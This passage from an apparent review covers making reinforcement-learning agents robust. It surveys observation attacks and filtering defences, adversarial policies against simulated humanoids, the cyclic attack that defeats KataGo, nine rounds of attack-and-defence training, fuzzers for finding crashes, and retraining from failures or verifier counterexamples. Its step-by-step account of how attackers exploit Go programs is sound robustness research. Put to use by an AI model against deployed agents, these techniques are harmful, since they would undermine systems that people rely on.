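Testing one method on one task at this scale took 1,382 CPU-hours, or about 58 days on a single processor core, not counting the search for good training settings. Random searches with up to 56 attack settings took less computation, but none found a stronger attack than the full search.

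Some defences do more harm than the attacks. In *RoAd-RL*, Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) tested 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence in a simulated moon landing and a highway driving task. Their defences filter the agent's observations while it runs, for example by averaging the last three, without retraining it. The score is the agent's average return over several attack sizes divided by its return with neither attack nor filter, so 1 means no loss.

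On the landing task, a ten-step gradient attack reduced one agent's score to 0.59, and averaging recent observations raised it to 0.75. Another agent scored 0.79 under a one-step attack. Adding a detector that replaced suspicious observations with earlier ones lowered its score to −2.02. The score was almost the same under the other attacks, so the detector caused the drop. On the highway, one agent lost nothing under attack but scored only about 0.16 with the detector. Averaging nearly halved the same agent's score, although Mohan and colleagues describe averaging as consistently strong. They tested only standard gradient attacks, not learned attackers, so even the favourable results may be too optimistic.

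### Protection against other adversaries

An agent can also overfit to the particular adversary it trains against. Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind at a given spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there, and may fall when the wind stops or turns. A more random adversary doesn't solve this, because gusts from both sides cancel out on average. The robot then never learns to handle a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

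"Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations" describes training each agent against a population of adversaries, with one drawn at random for every run. For example, once the agent can cope with wind from the north, another adversary can gain by blowing from the south. In tests on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah, training against a single adversary did not reliably make agents more robust to changes in mass and friction, and newly trained adversaries could easily exploit those agents. Training against populations improved robustness on all three tasks, and the agents held up better against new adversaries. However, each adversary learns only from the runs it takes part in, so a larger population gives each one less training.

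Even a large population of adversaries covers only the kind of interference the designers simulate. The adversaries in these tests added their own actions to the agent's, and Vinitsky and colleagues note that such an adversary can't reproduce the effects of many changes in mass or friction. Pinto's agents always saw their true state, so they had no practice with false readings, and Zhang's agents had no practice with pushes. Within one type of interference, a fairer test is to attack the finished agent with an adversary it didn't face in training. *UACER* (2025) freezes the agent after training, then trains a new adversary against it.

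## Known attacks and newly trained attackers in Go and simulated robot games

A repaired agent that beats an attacker it used to lose to may no longer have the underlying weakness, or it may only have learned to handle that one opponent. Training a new attacker after the repair can show which is true. The clearest results come from two-player games, where the attacker is the other player and can affect the agent only through its own moves, not by falsifying the agent's observations.

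### A blocker that wins by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked simulated robots trained by self-play, against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The ordinary blocker won about 48% of games. Gleave and colleagues kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, with a reward only for winning. This adversary won about 87% of games after training for less than 3% as many steps as the runner. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up, and the runner fell over without any contact between them.

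The runner fell because of what it observed. When the researchers replaced the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value, the runner won 99% of games. The same change raised the ordinary blocker's win rate to 78%. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so an unfamiliar opponent was not enough to cause the falls.

To repair the runner, Gleave and colleagues kept training it against the adversary. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to about 10%, but the runner forgot how to play against the ordinary blocker. They also tried training the runner against either the adversary or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. This runner resisted the adversary about as well and forgot less, although the ordinary blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

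New adversaries trained against the two repaired runners won at least as often as the first adversary had before the repair. They won in a new way, by lying flat on the ground and tripping the runner. They also beat the original runner, so it had probably been easy to trip all along. Gleave and colleagues still saw some promise in the repair, because the new adversaries had to make contact with the runner and could not win just by confusing it. They suggested training for longer against a growing pool of adversaries. These results come from one game and one original runner.

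Testing an agent only against the attacker it trained against can miss remaining weaknesses. Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an attacker that alters a simulated robot's motor commands to steer it to the wrong goal. After the robot trained against this attacker, it reached the wrong goal 6.0 times per run under attack, down from 10.8, and the right goal 5.7 times, up from 1.0. Without an attack, it reached the right goal 9.4 times, down from 11.5. But the attack results come from tests against the same attacker the robot had trained against. Lee and colleagues expect an attacker to work badly against an agent that has changed a lot, until the attacker retrains too. Part of the improvement may therefore have come simply from changing the robot.

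*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar problem in settings with many agents. Victims that had retrained against an attack lost their robustness when the attackers also retrained and made up a different share of the agents.

### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

The robots in these games were not especially good at their tasks, so a stronger agent might not have such weaknesses. Go is a good test of this because the best programs play far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

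In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. It has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search that uses the network to look ahead. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

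The cyclic attack, which defeats KataGo, works as follows:

1. The attacker builds a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a ring.
2. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
3. KataGo could still save the ring, usually by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker occupies the last empty point next to the ring and captures all of it, which decides the game.

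KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate can stay high for many moves after the ring can no longer be saved. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

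Wang and colleagues first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still affect the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. A new attacker trained against the patched program learned the cyclic attack, which worked just as well without the patch. The repair had exposed a weakness that was already there, as with the runner that was easy to trip.

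More search made KataGo harder to beat, but the attacker still won most games. It won 97% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, enough to play well above human level, and 72% when KataGo used ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

### Practice games that start from an attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of the program's training games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions. The current version of KataGo played both sides from there, so only the starting positions were fixed. The network learned better moves from the search and learned who had been winning from the result, so nobody had to write down the correct reply.

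This training worked against the known attacker, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version at only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different cyclic attack.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the test on later versions, which had received at least three times as much of this training. In the table, an attacker's share of compute is its total training computation, including any inherited from an earlier attacker, divided by KataGo's. All the attackers used 600 visits per move.

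| KataGo version | Attacker | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic, trained further | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
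| December 2023 | New cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, apparently predicting that it can take one back. But a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a seemingly lost group of the attacker's stones survives.

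The last two versions in the table show the effect of one round of repair. In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift attack and the new cyclic attack to the practice games. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 cyclic attacker further against the May version, for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, and it won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. Training the May version had taken the equivalent of about 41,500 days on the same processor. The attacker was still improving when the researchers stopped its training to save computing time.

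### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Someone has to find each attack before its positions can go into the practice games. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate this with the alternating training described earlier, but with much longer turns. They started from the undefended 2022 version of KataGo and the original cyclic attacker, and repeated two steps nine times:

1. Train the defender until its win rate against the latest attacker levels off. The defender plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself.
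2. Train the attacker against a frozen copy of the new defender, until it wins most games at a chosen amount of search or the computing budget runs out.

The defence worked well against old attackers. At 256 visits, each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. It also usually beat all the earlier ones, probably because its training data still included games from every previous round. Counterexample-guided repair similarly protects old fixes by keeping every counterexample. The defenders rarely reached a 100% win rate, though, even against attackers that were weak players.

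The final defender did much worse against attackers it had not faced before. The ninth-round attacker, trained after the defence was finished, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536, with 26% of the defender's compute. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that the defenders' robustness did not transfer to unseen adversaries.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers against the final defender without access to the earlier ones. The first won 81% of games at 512 visits with 5% of the defender's compute, and the second won 91% with 9%. At 4,096 visits, they won only 4% and 5%. All three new attackers used variants of the cyclic attack.

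The defence also made the agent somewhat weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the final defender lost about two thirds of its games against the version of KataGo it had started from, though it still played far better than any human.

Over the nine rounds, the attackers trained for 5,114 GPU-days and the defenders for 282, so finding attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

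One attacker's failure is weak evidence that an agent is safe. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new attacker did badly against its defender once the defender searched a little. But the ninth attacker beat those defenders too, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck on poor strategies. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

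### A different kind of network

KataGo's developer had suggested that its convolutional network might be another cause. The network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch through self-play, without any games against attackers. At 65,536 visits per move, it won two of three games against professional players.

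The original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. This comparison is less favourable to the attacker than it looks because, counting the training it inherited, the attacker had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The further training alone took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for training the transformer.

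The ring itself caused the transformer's mistakes. In an 11 × 11 ring position that was winning for Black, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When the researchers swapped a single stone to break the ring, the estimate dropped to 1.7%, which was about right. A convolutional network trained in the same way also lost to the transformer's attacker. Both networks became vulnerable to cyclic attacks early in training and did not become noticeably less vulnerable as they grew stronger. The choice of network is therefore probably not the main cause, though a much deeper transformer or another design might still do better.

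Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They tested it against the original cyclic attacker in 720 games that began from 24 recorded positions that already contained a ring. The attack succeeded in 23.9% of games, compared with 70.4% against a purely convolutional network of the same depth. The mixed network also predicted more accurately which side would end up owning the stones in the ring. However, both networks learned from human games, not self-play, and the attacker had trained against KataGo. The experiment shows that a network's design can affect how well it handles known rings, but it didn't test the mixed network against an attacker trained to beat it.

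### Why the weakness survives

A likely cause of these failures is that the defender practised on too few kinds of ring. Outdated data and missing labels can't explain the failures, because in the nine rounds the defender played its own moves against a recent attacker and every game had a clear result.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play leaves these flaws in place, because an agent that only plays against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, which doesn't exploit its mistakes. KataGo's developer, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, adds that rings are rare in self-play and have an enormous number of variants. The ring can be large or small, the group inside it can be safe or doomed, and each group can have more or fewer empty points next to it. What the network learns about ordinary groups doesn't carry over well enough to rings, so many separate flaws remain. An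 attacker finds one or two of them, and its training then gives it little incentive to find others.

The attacks found so far fit this account. Over the nine rounds, the ring and the group inside it changed in size, shape and position, and each change defeated a defender that could handle the earlier attacks. But a human player who knows how to beat one cyclic attack can almost certainly beat the rest, usually by capturing the group inside the ring in time.

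Two agents repaired in different ways shared some flaws. The ninth attacker won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 version, which had practised from hand-written positions, even though the attacker had never trained against that version. But the cyclic attacker trained against the December version won only 5% of games against the final defender of the nine rounds.

In one layer of KataGo's network, Wang and colleagues found a few groups of units whose activity changed sharply when the researchers altered one stone to break a ring. Training KataGo on attack positions had changed the activity of these units in a similar way. This repair therefore seems to have affected a relevant part of the network without teaching it a general rule about rings.

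The same approach has worked on a narrower problem, the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening sequence that early versions of KataGo misplayed. The developer eventually corrected this by adding positions from the opening to the practice games. The transformer had no such positions in its training, and its only loss in the three games against professionals was largely due to this opening. Hand-picked starting positions can probably cover most of a single opening, but not every possible ring.

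The gift attack seems to have a different cause. According to the developer, similar shapes come up fairly often in real games, where the rule against repetition makes no difference and giving up the stones is harmless. The network's predictions for the attack positions didn't change when the developer switched to another version of the rule. The network had probably learned to ignore the rule in such shapes because it almost never matters there.

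### Attacks became harder

The repairs did make attacks less reliable. The undefended KataGo lost 72% of games even at ten million visits per move, whereas the May 2024 version lost 56% at 65,536 visits. The gift attacker's success fell sharply once KataGo used more than about 1,000 visits. The two separately trained attackers in the nine-round experiment stopped improving before they could beat a defender that searched deeply.

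Later attackers also took more compute to train, though not by every measure. The original attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, the one that beat the May 2024 version took 3,671 in total, and the ninth-round attacker took 7,337. However, KataGo's own training also grew, so the attacker that beat the May version still used only 9% as much compute as KataGo, about the same share as before any defence. At low search, the final defender of the nine rounds was no harder to beat than the undefended program. One of the newly trained attackers won over 60% of games against it at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less than the original attacker had needed to learn to beat the undefended program.

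Some of the newer attacks were harder for people to copy. The expert who had reproduced the original attack needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 visits using the cyclic attack developed against it. With the larger ring from 2024, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. He could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo did almost no search.

The test also favours the attacker in some ways. Attackers could query the defender's network without limit, even during a game to predict its replies, while the network itself stayed fixed. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender that keeps learning while under attack might do better. However, they expected robust agents to be unusually easy to build in Go, since the programs are far stronger than any human and an opponent can only make legal moves. Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually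 vulnerable.

It is still unclear whether enough training of this kind would remove the weakness. Wang and colleagues think that much more of it might make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might protect a Go program fully, but they would first need a much more efficient way to find varied attacks. They also suggest replacing self-play with methods that train against a whole population of strategies. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024. Neither their paper nor the one by Ju and colleagues, both revised in 2025, reports a Go program that withstands a newly trained attacker.

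## Finding failures and retraining from the states before them

The Go attackers took hundreds or thousands of GPU-days to train, and each exploited only one or two flaws. Many agents have no opponent, though, and fail because of their circumstances, such as a sharp bend in the road or an awkward starting pose. For these agents, a tester can search the possible starting situations directly. The agent can then practise from a situation that led to failure, or from a state shortly before the failure, and learn from rewards instead of labelled actions.

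### Failures too rare for random testing

Testers usually run the agent from random starting situations and count the failures. If a run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is about e^(−pn). This chance is still about 37% after 1/p runs, and it drops to 5% after about 3/p runs.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed how much random testing it takes to find failures in two kinds of trained agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if the car hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid standing and failed if the humanoid fell. The median driving agent failed once in 1,000 runs, and the median humanoid agent once in 110,000. A tester would need about 330,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing that humanoid fall at least once, more than the roughly 275,000 runs it took to train the agent.

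An agent that rarely fails during training has few chances to learn from its failures. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved during training and found that its reliability went up and down instead of improving steadily. Random testing found no failures in 36 of the 50 versions, so it couldn't show which of those 36 was safest.

### Clues from weaker agents

Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often, and often in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues used this to guide the search:

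1. During training, record each starting situation, how far training has progressed, how much random noise the agent adds to its actions, and whether the run fails.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure from this information.
3. To test the finished agent, draw 10,000 random starting poses (or 1,000 random tracks for the driving agent) and run it only from the one with the highest predicted probability. Repeat with new draws until the agent fails.

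The predicted probabilities can be far too high, as long as they rank the situations roughly correctly. If a weak agent fails in 20% of runs from one pose and 2% from another, and the finished agent fails 1,000 times less often from both, a predictor trained on the weak agent still ranks the first pose as more dangerous.

The table gives medians over five agents for each task. The time for the guided search includes training the predictor.

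| Task | Random runs per failure | Guided runs per failure | Random search time | Guided search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 77 hours | 76 minutes |

In the median case, the guided search needed 198 times fewer runs for driving and 3,100 times fewer for the humanoid. A simpler method reruns the finished agent from every situation in which it failed during training. This often worked for the humanoid, but it found no failures for one of the five agents. That agent had learned to handle those poses without becoming safe in general. Similarly, KataGo's repaired versions beat the attackers they had practised against but lost to new ones.

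The method depends on the finished agent failing in ways related to its earlier failures. A repair could remove the old kind of failure and introduce an unrelated one, so the predictor may need new data after each repair.

A guided search also overstates how often an agent fails, so Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure to estimate the true rate. If the search picks a situation 50 times as often as it would normally occur, a failure there counts as one fiftieth of a failure. With this correction, 15,000 runs were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, whereas random sampling needed 510,000.

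They did not retrain any agent on the failures they found. However, they had already trained the driving agent on tracks with sharper bends than the test tracks, which cut its failure rate by a factor of about 20. Practice in harder situations can therefore help a lot, at least when someone knows in advance what makes a situation hard.

### Programs that mutate test cases

Software engineers have long used fuzzers, which are programs that make small changes to test cases to provoke failures. For an agent, the test case is usually a starting state, such as the positions of other cars. *MDPFuzz* (2021) introduced a fuzzer that begins with a pool of random starting states, changes one of them slightly and runs the agent. It adds the new state to the pool if the agent earns less reward than before, or if the run looks different enough from earlier ones. The second rule keeps the search from getting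 stuck. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, a version without it found hardly any new crashes after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more over the next eight.

The same paper includes a supervised repair. The researchers labelled each moment of the recorded crashes by hand with the instruction that would have avoided the collision, then fine-tuned the networks on these labels together with ordinary flights. Afterwards, the fuzzer found 29 crashes in 12 hours, down from 139, and the average reward on ordinary flights stayed the same. Labelling was feasible because each network chooses among only five instructions, but it would be much harder for a walking robot with continuous joint movements.

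*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared an updated version of MDPFuzz with four other fuzzers and random testing. The comparison used three tasks: driving an underpowered car up a hill, walking over rough ground on two legs (BipedalWalker), and driving through a simulated city (CARLA). Each method had 12 hours per task, and the researchers repeated every test five times.

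A fuzzer can easily create situations that no agent could survive. To exclude these, Kang and colleagues ran a second, independently trained policy from the same start and counted a crash only if the second policy succeeded. In random tests, the second policies failed in 0% of cases on the first two tasks and 2.5% in CARLA. The check also discards avoidable crashes if the second policy also fails.

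The table shows the average number of crashes each method found on the two harder tasks, and the average number of kinds of crash, which the researchers counted by grouping similar trajectories.

| Method | BipedalWalker: crashes | Kinds | CARLA: crashes | Kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |
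| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |

QDFuzz looks for crashes that differ in behaviour, and G-Model generates test cases with a diffusion model, the type of network often used to create images. CureFuzz favours situations that a prediction network identifies as unfamiliar, and SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous ones.

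Random testing did well on the walking task because it is fast. 1.8% of its tests ended in a crash, compared with 5.6% for QDFuzz, but it ran more than three times as many tests. Choosing tests well mattered more in CARLA, because the simulator is so slow that every method ran only about 2,000 tests.

Kang and colleagues describe a trade-off between the number of crashes and their variety. The trade-off is clearest in CARLA, where MDPFuzz found the most crashes but only two kinds. On the walking task, however, the three methods that found the most crashes also found the most kinds. SeqDivFuzz found few crashes on that task, and although they began on more varied ground than any other method's, the robot fell in only two ways. The CARLA counts are also uncertain, because for three fuzzers, including MDPFuzz, they typically varied between runs by more than half their average.

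The methods rarely found crashes from the same original starting states, so an agent that survives one fuzzer may still have many failures that another would find. The large crash totals can also overstate the number of underlying flaws. Two crashes count as different if their starting states or paths differ at all, so thousands of crashes may come from a few flaws.

### Retraining on stored crashes

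Kang and colleagues then used the crashes to repair the walking agent. They left out CARLA because training there would have taken over a month. The walking agent learns from a replay buffer, so they filled one with 10,000 steps from crashes and 90,000 from the agent's original training. Each record holds the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the run ended. They sampled each crash step ten times as often as an ordinary one, so slightly over half of the training data came from crashes. The agent made 50,000 small updates from this buffer without acting in the environment.

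They repeated this with the crashes from each method, then ran all six methods again on each repaired agent. They also tested the agents on 1,000 random cases, 16 of which the original agent had failed. In the table, the counts for the random cases come from the paper's percentages, and "new failures" are cases that the original agent had handled correctly.

| Source of the crashes | Change in crashes found by the same method | Other methods that found more crashes than before | Failures in 1,000 random cases | New failures among them |
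|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | 1 of 5 | 26 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | −20% | 1 of 5 | 13 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 0% | 3 of 5 | 17 | 13 |
| G-Model | −14% | 4 of 5 | 13 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | −12% | 0 of 5 | 16 | 14 |
| QDFuzz | −42% | 3 of 5 | 19 | 15 |

When each repaired agent was tested with the method that had supplied its training crashes, QDFuzz produced the best repair. But MDPFuzz found 31% more crashes after that repair than before. Training on crashes from four of the other methods reduced the number QDFuzz found by 51 to 80%, more than training on QDFuzz's own crashes did. Random testing found 48% more crashes after the agent was trained on CureFuzz's.

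Only retraining on the crashes from SeqDivFuzz made the agent more robust against all six methods, with reductions of 2% to 80%. SeqDivFuzz had found by far the fewest crashes, so the number of crashes did not decide the result. Kang and colleagues credit the way it removes redundant cases. The variety of its starting terrain may also have helped, but one repair on one task is not enough to tell.

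Every repair caused new failures. The agent trained on SeqDivFuzz's crashes avoided 14 of the original 16 failures in the random cases but introduced 14 others. The two best repairs reduced the total only from 16 to 13, a difference too small to be good evidence of improvement.

Kang and colleagues suggest that unusual crashes shift the training data too far from what the agent normally encounters. Another likely reason is that the buffer shows which actions of the old policy led to crashes, but contains no attempts to avoid them and no states that the repaired policy reaches. Stored crashes worked better for predicting crashes than for repairing the policy. A classifier trained on the last 25 steps before one method's crashes recognised the steps before the other methods' crashes with 93 to 100% accuracy. This is an easier task than repair, since a fall is often obvious by then.

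### Starting again before the failure

If a simulator can save and restore its state, the agent can try again from a state before the failure. The new attempts are on-policy data from the part of the task where the agent fails, and a situation that normally comes up once in 100,000 runs can become a regular part of training.

The restart has to be early enough for the agent to avoid the failure. For the braking car, 20 steps before the crash is too late. At 30 steps before the crash, the car is 50 m from the wall and can still stop if it begins to brake at any of its next six decisions. If the agent explores, some attempts will succeed and earn higher rewards than those that crash.

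How far before a failure the agent should restart varies from one failure to the next. AeroRSI's drones restart from points between 1 and 16 actions before a failure. *SimPT* (2026) restores the most recent saved state first, then earlier ones, until it reaches one from which a programmed expert can complete the task. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) turns one failure into many practice starts by slightly changing the positions of the robot and nearby objects.

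*CounterPlay* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether restarts are enough to improve a neural policy for simulated driving. The policy had already trained for 100 billion steps by driving among copies of itself, and it scored 58.5 out of 100 on 1,000 difficult traffic situations. Another billion steps of ordinary training raised the score only to 58.7. When the extra billion steps instead included restarts from eight decisions (0.8 seconds) before each failure, the score stayed at 58.5.

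In most of its failures, the car waited too long for a gap in traffic and ran out of time. Going back 0.8 seconds hardly helps with that, and from an earlier state the same policy will probably just wait again. Wei and colleagues therefore changed both the restart point and the behaviour:

1. While the policy drives, save the state every five decisions, along with the policy's estimate of its future reward.
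2. After a failure, look for the most recent saved state with an estimate at least halfway between the estimate at the failure and the highest one in the preceding six seconds. If these are 2 and 10, the restart needs an estimate of at least 6.
3. Retry from there in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive. The policy receives the reward weights as an input, so changing the weights changes its style.
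4. Keep a retry only if it completes the task without causing another vehicle to crash or leave the road, or to do so earlier than before. Repeat it once with new random numbers, then train the policy to drive this way in its normal style.

This raised the score to 66.6. With fixed restarts one, three or five seconds before the failure, the scores were 62.8, 65.2 and 64.6. Without the change of style, the score was 59.8. On this task, giving the policy something different to try mattered more than choosing the exact restart point.

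The repaired policy improved mostly at getting through traffic. It completed 46% of the tasks on which the original had run out of time, compared with 5% after ordinary further training. It caused collisions in 2.6% of tasks, down from 3.8% for the original but slightly more than the 2.2% after ordinary further training. It also failed 4.9% of the tasks that the original had completed, compared with 3.7% after ordinary further training, even though ordinary driving made up most of its training data.

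### Counterexamples from a verifier

All these searches can miss failures. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) replaced the search with a verifier and trained their policies on the possible failures the verifier found. These policies are decision trees, not neural networks. A decision tree compares one number at a time with a threshold, for example checking whether the distance is less than 30 m, until it reaches a leaf that specifies the action. All states in the same leaf get the same action, which makes verification much easier.

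The researchers showed why proof is needed on CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. They tested six trees with near-perfect average returns and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One tree, which another method had extracted from a neural network, failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a one in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

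VESPA repairs a tree in a loop:

1. **Verify.** Start with a box that contains all possible starting states. Cut the box wherever the tree switches to a different action, and calculate where each piece can be one step later. Repeat for 200 steps or until a piece reaches an unsafe state.
2. **Trace back.** For each piece that reaches an unsafe state, undo the recorded actions one by one to find the region it came from. On CartPole, this goes back ten steps, since a policy can learn nothing from a state in which the pole has already fallen.
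3. **Mix.** Start half of the training runs in these earlier regions and half in the usual starting states.
4. **Fine-tune.** Train the tree with PPO for 100,000 steps. Each run lasts only for the steps that remain of the original 200.
5. **Verify again.** On CartPole, keep the new tree only if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps as the old one. Otherwise, discard it and repeat the fine-tuning with a different random seed.

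Suppose the braking car's starting distance ranges from 29 to 33 m and the rule is to brake at 30 m or less. The verifier cuts the range at 30 m. Holding moves the upper piece to between 28 and 31 m, so the verifier has to cut it again at the next step. The number of pieces can grow quickly, which limits how many steps ahead the verifier can check.

The distribution of starting states in step 3 is

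$$D_{\text{start}}(s)=(1-p)\,D_0(s)+p\cdot\frac{1}{|\hat B|}\sum_{b\in\hat B}U_b(s)$$

where D₀ is the usual distribution, B̂ is the set of earlier regions, U picks a state evenly from one region, and p is 0.5. If there are five regions, each supplies a tenth of the training runs, however small it is. This is how a failure that random testing would almost never find can have a large effect on training. The usual starting states are there to keep the policy from forgetting its ordinary task.

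To measure how much the counterexamples contributed, König and colleagues ran the same loop with p = 0, so that every training run began in a usual starting state. They still used the verifier to choose which trees to keep. The second task was MountainCarContinuous, in which a car must reach a hilltop within 200 steps from every starting position.

| Measure | Before repair | Same loop without counterexamples | VESPA |
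|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average number of steps proven safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| CartPole: average return (maximum 500) | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| MountainCarContinuous: runs ending with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| MountainCarContinuous: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the counterexamples mainly saved time. VESPA reached 85 proven steps after two rounds, while the loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds. No run produced a proof for all 200 steps, and 40 of VESPA's 48 runs ended because the verifier ran out of memory. On MountainCarContinuous, 46 runs succeeded without any counterexamples, so much of the improvement came from further training and from keeping only trees that passed the verifier. VESPA traced failures on this task back to the start, so retraining began from difficult starting positions rather than from states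 in the middle of a run.

Most trees lost little return on CartPole after VESPA, and the median was still 492, but some lost a great deal. König and colleagues point out that training runs stopped at 200 steps, whereas the return is measured over 500. But the loop without counterexamples had the same limit and lost only 19 points on average, compared with VESPA's 73. Much of the difference probably comes from starting runs at counterexamples, which also makes the runs shorter.

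Some counterexamples may also be false alarms, because the calculated boxes can be slightly larger than the set of states the policy can reach. This hardly mattered on MountainCarContinuous, where 98.6% of the starting regions that could not be proven safe contained a real failure. On CartPole, the researchers split the starting states behind the first apparent violation into 16 smaller pieces and verified them again. The violation disappeared at that step in 16 of 21 cases. Training from these regions still seems to have helped, perhaps because they lie close to real failures.

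### Neural policies on a grid of cells

The decision boundaries of a neural network don't run parallel to the axes, so a verifier can't cut a box into exact pieces as it does for a tree. In *Trainify*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by dividing the state space into cells and giving the network the boundaries of the current cell instead of the exact state. The network therefore outputs the same action everywhere in the cell.

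To verify the policy, the program computes the action for each cell once and works out which cells the agent can reach next. In one task, a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. If the car is in the cell with positions between 0 and 0.2 and velocities between 0 and 0.02, and the network applies a force of 0.001, its next position is between 0 and 0.22. The program calculates the range of the next velocity in the same way and draws an arrow from the current cell to every cell that overlaps both ranges. A standard model checker can then test the resulting finite map of cells and arrows against requirements such as "the car always reaches the top".

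If a requirement fails in a cell, Jin and colleagues split that cell and continue training. For example, splitting the position range from 0 to 0.2 in half lets the network choose a different action in each half. Trainify therefore uses counterexamples to find where the agent needs to make finer distinctions, whereas VESPA uses them to select the situations it should practise. Trainify can't repair an existing network that takes exact states as input, because the policy has to train on cells from the beginning.

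Jin and colleagues tested the method on six small control tasks, with 16 combinations of task, network and requirement. Every policy trained on cells passed verification and earned about the same reward as an ordinarily trained policy. A separate verifier proved the requirement for the ordinary policies in 8 of the 16 combinations. In the other 8, it either gave no answer or couldn't handle the requirement, and simulations revealed violations in three of them. For the larger of two networks on the hill task, verification took 29 seconds with cells and about an hour with the separate verifier. Network size makes little difference when the program needs only one action per cell.

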